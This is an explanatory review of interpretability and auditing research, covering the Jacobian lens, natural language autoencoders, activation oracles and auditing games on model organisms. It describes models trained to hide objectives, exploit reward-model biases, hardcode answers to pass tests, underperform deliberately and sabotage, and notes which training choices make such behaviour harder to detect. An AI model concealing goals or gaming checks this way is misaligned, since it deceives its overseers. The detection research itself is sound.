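All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the team found the smallest share of neurons it could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

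In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other families, sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite. Part of this increase could be due to the method, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit.

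At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read 286,000 labels, which cover a single token. Nobody has to read them all by hand, and a particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces the neurons behind a given output. But accounting for nearly everything a model does with a text takes more work as the model grows, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

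The replication also makes the original figure look less impressive. Tigges and colleagues did not count the shared expert, whose neurons all stayed on. Counting them raises the share of active neurons their model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

The router can also make neurons look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to only a few distinct tokens because the router had already sorted the tokens before they arrived. When the team sorted them with a standard clustering program instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling. The team has not run this check there. Cammarata's 90% figure has yet to be tested.

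### Which texts the results cover

Labels depend on the texts researchers use to find and test them. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, since the point of looking inside a model is to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A description that works only on familiar text might add little to what one could learn by reading the prompt.

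The post names several kinds of text that would make a better test, including jailbreaks and other malicious prompts, nonsense, odd tokens that make models misbehave, instructions that developers train models to follow, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Malicious prompts matter most for inspection. A neuron with a harmless label might do something else when a user disguises a request for a weapon as a story, and random web pages would not reveal this. Agents that write texts to activate neurons are not limited to an existing collection, but they start from the neuron's description, so their texts are likely to miss whatever it leaves out.

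### From labelled neurons to behaviour

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes some of the harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. This figure and Cammarata's 90% probably don't measure the same thing, since researchers could identify what most neurons do individually and still be unable to explain almost anything they do together.

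GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and, by the rough estimate given earlier, room for about 30 million facts, or about 100 per neuron. Most facts therefore have to come from combinations of neurons, so a complete list of its neurons could not be a list of what it knows. Labels such as "phosphorus", "temperature" and "toxic" could show an inspector where to start questioning the model, but they would not show whether it can combine these concepts into a working synthesis.

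Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models fully into interpretable components and describe how these work together, but this is no longer its main focus (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the past year it has turned to research that could help safety work within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and catching misbehaviour as it happens. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency and don't include any finding that neurons are unreadable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people monitoring it can rely less on what it writes and have more need to read its activations.

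## Studies that turn a model's internal state into words

An inspector who has a label for every active neuron still has to work out what hundreds of labels mean together. Several newer tools avoid this step by translating the whole residual stream at one token into text. The simplest produce a ranked list of words, and more elaborate ones write a paragraph or answer questions. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, an inspector could use such a tool to see what the model retrieves while it processes text about them.

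### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens takes the residual stream of an earlier layer and scores it against the vocabulary as if it came from the final layer. Geva and colleagues used essentially this method to find "quarterback" and "retired" in GPT-J's activations for Joe Montana. It needs no training, but it assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and an intermediate layer represented "spider" as (1, 0) but the final layer represented it as (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so the logit lens would miss "spider" in the intermediate layer.

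At Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for such changes with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Here the inputs are the numbers in h(t), the residual stream at token t after some layer, and the outputs are those in z(t′), the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. For each layer, the researchers calculate

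J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), over many texts and all t′ ≥ t

In the example, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). To read an activation h, they calculate

softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where U is the model's own table for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without J. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

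The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In a single text, the Jacobian mixes the general tendency to mention a concept with the concept's effects specific to that text. For example, a push towards "France" might mostly favour "Paris" in a question about capitals and "French" in a question about languages. These effects partly average out across texts, while the tendency to say "France" remains. Ten texts were enough to outperform older lenses. Counting later tokens also helps, because "basketball" is unlikely to directly follow "Michael Jordan" but quite likely to appear soon after.

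An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it skips the steps in between. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out that the answer depended on Mars before it could say "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network.

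### Swapping words inside the model

A word on the list might reflect something the model has computed but does not use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction, so they could measure an activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchange the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

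They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" already contains a bit of "6" and so changes the answer directly, because then both swaps should work at the same depth.

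One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the lens before the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

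Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. They split each representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part made up about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. The small part that the lens can read therefore seems to matter most for reasoning in several steps.

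### What the lens leaves out

At any layer, the lens accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, with about 25 words active at a time. Much of the rest tracks grammar and layout, but it can also contain information that affects the answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it was still using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

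In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked for the length of a line. An inspector who finds no trace of a subject in the lens therefore can't conclude that the model isn't using stored information about that subject.

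It is not clear how much this affects factual knowledge. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions but much worse on open trivia questions. Recognising a correct answer may depend less on what the lens reads than producing one does.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the list is mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether these layers hold nothing that can be put into words or whether the lens fails there. Pythia, which has 32 layers, looks up an athlete's sport in layers 2 to 6. If Claude models look up facts equally early, the lens can show the result only in later layers, and only if it is still in the residual stream.

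The lens also has directions only for single-token concepts. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on chatbots, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Many chemical names would break into less helpful pieces. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests longer names by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate and comparing it with the activation. The method needs a list of candidates, which it generates from the source text and a clue about the first token. Even with better names, the result would be a list of separate concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related, and a list of chemicals and temperatures would not show which belongs to which step.

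### An outside review and a detector test

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to review the research. Nanda found the swaps in multi-step reasoning convincing. He and two junior researchers reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 texts. On some Qwen prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the objection about "ant" and "6" may apply to those prompts.

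The group also noticed Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" in the lens's output when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for these phrases. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, but that the lens cannot show it because they have no single token for it.

Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, because concepts don't correspond neatly to tokens and averaging over ordinary text is a crude way of finding directions. The review recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses about why a model did something, but expresses more doubt about using it to confirm them.

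A commenter on the review tested the lens as a detector, with criteria fixed in advance, using a public lens for Qwen 2.5 7B and a model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690, so an inspector could have got most of the result by counting words, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set. On control examples without a hidden property, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter counts this as chance and concludes that the lens did not produce false signs of concealment. However, the uncertainty range was 0.532 to 0.659, so if guessing scores 0.5, there may have been a slight false signal. The test covered only one small model and one behaviour.

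### Natural language autoencoders

A paragraph can express what a list of words can't, such as which chemical belongs to which step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate activations into text and back. The process works as follows:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers save one activation h, usually from about two thirds of the way through the network.
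2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. It never sees the text that produced h.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error |h − ĥ|², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

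If h̄ is the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of the network as input. Both copies are therefore first trained on activations paired with summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor also needs a further calculation to convert its internal state, which comes from reading a description, into h, which comes from reading the original text.

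The explanations can reveal what the model has not yet written. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time and some verses were odd, but it suggests that the explanation reflected a plan.

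### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

The training score compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the text between them is true or even readable. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the explanations became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To see whether the final explanations contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

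An explanation can still be wrong when read in its ordinary meaning. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated the false statement that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. Such a mistake may lower the explanation's score only slightly. The researchers scale all activations to length 1, and if ĥ also has length 1, the error is 2 − 2c, where c is the overlap between h and ĥ. Suppose the wrong chronicle still results in a ĥ related to Korean history, with an overlap of 0.9. The error is then 0.2. If the average squared distance from h̄ is close to 1, the explanation scores about 0.8, at the top of the range that the real NLAs reached.

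Some invented details were less closely related to the text. In the couplet about the carrot, the explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim from an explanation generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

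Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the explanations for themes and confirming them by other methods. Lin and Chanin also warn users about invented content in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces public versions for the open models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. This seriously limits the search for a dangerous procedure, because a news report and a working synthesis might share the theme of chemical weapons, and an NLA often gets details wrong, such as the temperatures and quantities that distinguish them.

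The researchers could count these errors because they had the original text. Nobody can check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning this way, and the verbalizer might add its own inferences. If an activation contains only the name Michael Jordan, the verbalizer could still write "basketball" because its own weights link the name to the sport. This may not matter much to an inspector who only wants to know whether the model's weights hold a fact, since the verbalizer started with the same weights. But the answer would be misleading as evidence that the model was using the fact at that moment.

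Researchers disagree about how much reconstruction training helps make explanations true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations on five sets of questions with known answers and found that they became more informative during training, although accuracy on one set rose only from 83% to 86%. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports less encouraging results from an experiment that varied the practice summaries for a Qwen model. A control NLA with the usual summaries explained 70% of the variance. During reconstruction training, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% in NLAs that started with plausible explanations, and rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in those that started with implausible ones. The experiment used a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's larger models. If it does, much of the explanations' plausibility comes from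 the summaries that Claude wrote.

Other groups are trying to make such translations more reliable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a separate model with 4 billion parameters decoded activations from larger models better than verbalizers matched to those models did. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which recovered the word for most of the models. An inspector could use this method to find out what further training has added to a model, but would need access to the version from before that training.

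### Activation oracles

An NLA's explanation may leave out what an inspector wants to know. With an activation oracle, the inspector can ask directly, for example, "What language is this text in?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model that receives activations as part of its prompt and answers a question about them.

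Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Some are about a hidden instruction that shaped the conversation, some are yes/no questions about a text's properties, and others ask for the tokens just before or after the activation. In one training example, a user has told the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle gets activations from a later part of the conversation and must describe how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

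Researchers check an oracle by giving it new kinds of questions whose answers they know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that slightly rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names. Some others tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering, a task they had been trained to do on millions of examples. These oracles had been trained to answer questions using a single narrow dataset, and better training would probably prevent some of the mistakes.

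The question itself can also suggest an answer, which is harder to prevent. If an inspector asks whether an activation concerns nerve agents, the oracle may answer yes and add convincing details that don't come from the activation. The inspector could check for this by asking the same question about activations from unrelated texts. If the answers hardly change, they probably come from the question.

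To train an oracle on questions about a model's hidden knowledge, someone must already know the answers. An inspector therefore has to hope that an oracle trained on instructions and text properties will also be right about stored procedures for making weapons. NLAs avoid this problem because they learn from activations alone after the practice stage, but an inspector can't direct them to a particular subject.

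### The same case with three tools

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. When a user wrote about drinking vodka alone at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned a Russian-speaking user at points well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found training data with prompts that had been translated into English and responses left in the original language. This fits the NLA's account that the model infers the user's "real" language from clues.

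The Jacobian lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka". Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator the top 25 words from a single layer, and it concluded that the model represented nothing Russian at that stage. They counted this as wrong because they used the NLA study's finding as the correct answer. The test with champagne shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to switch languages, but not that it represented a Russian speaker from the start. The lens may have missed a real representation, or the NLA may have overstated a vague one.

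Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that an activation oracle would have helped, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the user was Russian. If someone had asked, the oracle could have guessed that the answer was yes. They did not test this, and a general question such as "Which language will the reply be in?" might have worked.

The lens and the NLA agreed more closely on whether Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. At 792 points in audit transcripts, a simple measure based on two lens words, "fictional" and "simulation", separated the points that the NLA had flagged from the others with a score of 0.853 (guessing would score 0.5). Agreement between such different methods is some evidence for both, but they could share errors because both translate the same activations into language.

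### Knowledge that the text does not activate

Like other tools that read activations, the Jacobian lens, NLAs and activation oracles miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but not activated by the current input. If a model has stored a synthesis route for a nerve agent, even a perfect translation of its activations into words would probably not reveal that route while the model reads a bread recipe.

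An inspector can choose a text about nerve agents instead, but the experiment with line lengths suggests that the topic alone may not be enough. The same passage produced numbers in the lens only when the model had a question to answer about them. The inspector could therefore also vary the task, for example by asking the model to continue a laboratory protocol, correct an error in it or compare two methods. Backdoors are even harder to find this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other white-box tools can detect it.

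Translating directions in the residual stream partly avoids the need for a text. The Jacobian lens can translate any direction, such as a sparse autoencoder's feature or the neuron outputs that Shone and Dunlap read with it. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a feature that was most active on scientific prose, which someone might have labelled "technical writing". The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages that activated the feature turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Lin and Chanin gave feature directions to a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable descriptions, though they don't know why this works. An inspector could translate every neuron this way without choosing any prompts, but most facts would still be missing because they depend on combinations of neurons.

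## Audits of models with planted and with natural behaviour

Nobody can look up what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing when it answered an English message in Russian, so there is no sure way to settle a disagreement between two tools about it. Researchers can get around this problem by training a model to keep a secret, hold a false belief or behave oddly, then giving it to an investigator who doesn't know what they chose. They call this test an auditing game and the trained model a model organism. Because they know what they planted, they can count how often investigators find it with and without a given tool.

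Audits of models with planted behaviour can be scored only against that behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that their test models kept any quirks they already had, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it.

### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first such game in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model learned its hidden objective. It was first trained on artificial documents about an invented research paper from Oxford, which listed 52 supposed preferences of all reward models (the automatic graders used in training), such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

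Investigators could easily notice the chocolate, but to win they had to discover that the model behaved this way to exploit known faults in reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams succeeded. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but Anthropic explains that the successful interpretability tools worked by helping investigators trace the odd behaviour back to the training data, which an outside inspector will often not have.

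In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which can repeat it any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 42% of the time, though this figure reportedly pools many runs, and the agent won about 13% of single runs. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents about the invented paper. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text.

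Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) would work without those documents. They trained an NLA on generic text and gave it to an agent that could also talk to the model. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA to the answer. The NLA's explanations described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

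This is good evidence that a white-box tool can read something from a model that conversation rarely reveals. However, the researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Without such earlier work, an inspector of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When NLAs were trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, their output mentioned individual preferences but not the idea that connects them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, and they checked the grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but the change probably helped the NLA more than the other tools.

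NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented paper, searching alone worked well and the NLA was almost a distraction.

At a success rate of 15%, a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate detection rates, one unsuccessful run lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 50% to 46%. At 13% per run, five independent runs would find the objective about half the time, but repeated runs of the same agent probably tend to miss the same things.

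### Secrets that a model refuses to tell

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted simpler secrets and compared more ways of eliciting them. One type of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", in a guessing game but never says it. The training that planted the secret never included the word itself, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints. Another type tailors its answers, such as health advice, to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A third follows instructions written in Base64, a code that makes text look like random characters, and refuses to reveal what the instructions mean.

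A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of a tool. When the exchange was an ordinary conversation, both SAEs and the logit lens significantly improved the guesses in most cases. The same tools barely helped when the researchers applied them to the original models, so the useful information must have come largely from the planted secret.

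The results differed when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own also worked well. These black-box techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instructions. White-box tools beat the baseline for these two secrets but did worse than prefilling. For the guessing game, almost nothing worked at first, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

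Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools did worse because a model doesn't need to retrieve its secret to refuse a question about it. In many conversations, the secret was dormant and left no trace in the activations. An inspector who asks a model for a nerve-agent recipe and examines its activations during the refusal could miss the recipe for the same reason.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in many conversations. Others, such as inventing citations about AI safety or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set learned from 40,000 artificial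 documents about tests in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models readily confessed to their planted behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and trained the models not to confess in response. The weaker of two methods trained them only on corrected answers, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

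The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions, and it usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real inspector would receive a list with up to nine wrong guesses without knowing which one was right.

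With chat alone, the agent found 35.5% of the behaviours. Prefilling, writing the user's messages and plain text completion (continuing a text without any chat format) did not help when the agent operated them itself, with success rates of 34.5–35.0%. They became the three best tools when a second language model wrote many varied openings and the agent received all the results. The agent then found 58.0% of the behaviours with text completion, 53.2% with writing the user's messages and 51.6% with prefilling.

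Much of this success came from the models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper reached 86.6% after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour will tend to produce similar ones when asked to continue a text. A behaviour that nobody has written about might be much harder to find this way.

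The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, success stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did worse than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

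White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the right questions. An activation oracle raised the number to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. The researchers had used this behaviour, along with five others, to develop their tools, so the gain may be larger than it would be for an unfamiliar behaviour.

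Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. On the hardest AuditBench models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no black-box or white-box tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

### From a tool's output to a correct answer

An agent may fail to solve a case even when a tool produces useful evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

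Tools can also distract an agent. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations in which Petri, an automated tester, had probed the model for bad behaviour. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents with the summaries found more of the models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, but fewer of those that withhold information to protect animals, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Steering models towards honesty misled agents more directly, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

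The third reason is that evidence about a subject doesn't show what the model does with it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were closely related to the right answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not the strongest model available, so more capable agents may do somewhat better.

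Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on both saboteurs and harmless models. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and five models are too few to give reliable rates. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

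### Why planted behaviour can be easy to read

A tool that finds planted behaviour may be detecting a side effect of the planting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, and at each of the first five tokens calculated

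δ = average of (trained model's activation − original model's activation)

These web texts were unrelated to what the researchers had planted, but δ often revealed the planted content when the researchers translated δ into words or used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

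An agent with access to δ and up to five questions to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without δ did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with δ got most of the details right for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting, which could happen as follows. Suppose baking words make up 10% of the words in the training documents but 0.1% of ordinary text, and the model can't yet tell what a text is about. If it raises its probability for baking words from 0.1% to 10% in every context, its average loss on the training documents falls by about 0.37 per token. The same change would raise its loss on ordinary text by about 0.10 per token, but the training data contain no ordinary text, so training doesn't penalise the change.

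To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the trained model's activation along δ with the corresponding component from the original model. All three models they tested then did worse on the training documents. Two did better on ordinary text, as expected if δ results from overfitting. The third did slightly worse, but replacing the components along other directions disturbed that model about as much.

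Ordinary text in the training data should therefore weaken the traces, and Minder and colleagues found that it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten planted documents made a significant difference, and with equal amounts the agents no longer identified even the general subject on average. However, some models also learned the false facts less well. Similarly, in an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the guessing-game models without unrelated conversations, and white-box tools were unrealistically effective. They later added ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret.

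Broad training to make a model useful in chat left little or no such trace. The method also needs the earlier version of the model, as do other comparisons of a model before and after training. An inspector who wants to know whether a model learned a nerve-agent synthesis from the web during its original training has no version that lacks only that knowledge.

Adding ordinary text may not be enough to make a test realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models of about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model simply because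 its quirk is stronger.

How easily tools could read a quirk varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods often changed from one quirk or tool to another. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle, mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two cases and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Reordering the training data changed the results much less, so random variation in training is probably not the main reason for these differences, though the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

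Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the developer's own data for a late stage of training, instead of adding them afterwards. They were also hard to find in "student" models, which had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified 16.3% of the quirks in student models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used for direct training had an unnatural style, which the students did not pick up because they saw the quirk only among otherwise normal answers. They expect behaviour from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect. If so, success rates in auditing games are probably higher than the same tools would achieve on a commercial model.

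### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviour that had developed without anyone planting it. They still needed questions with known answers, and they got them by experimenting on prompts. Their automated method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), worked like this in the main test:

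1. The target model answers 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes/no question that identifies it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10–15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time, and another model uses the question to count how many still show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

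For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

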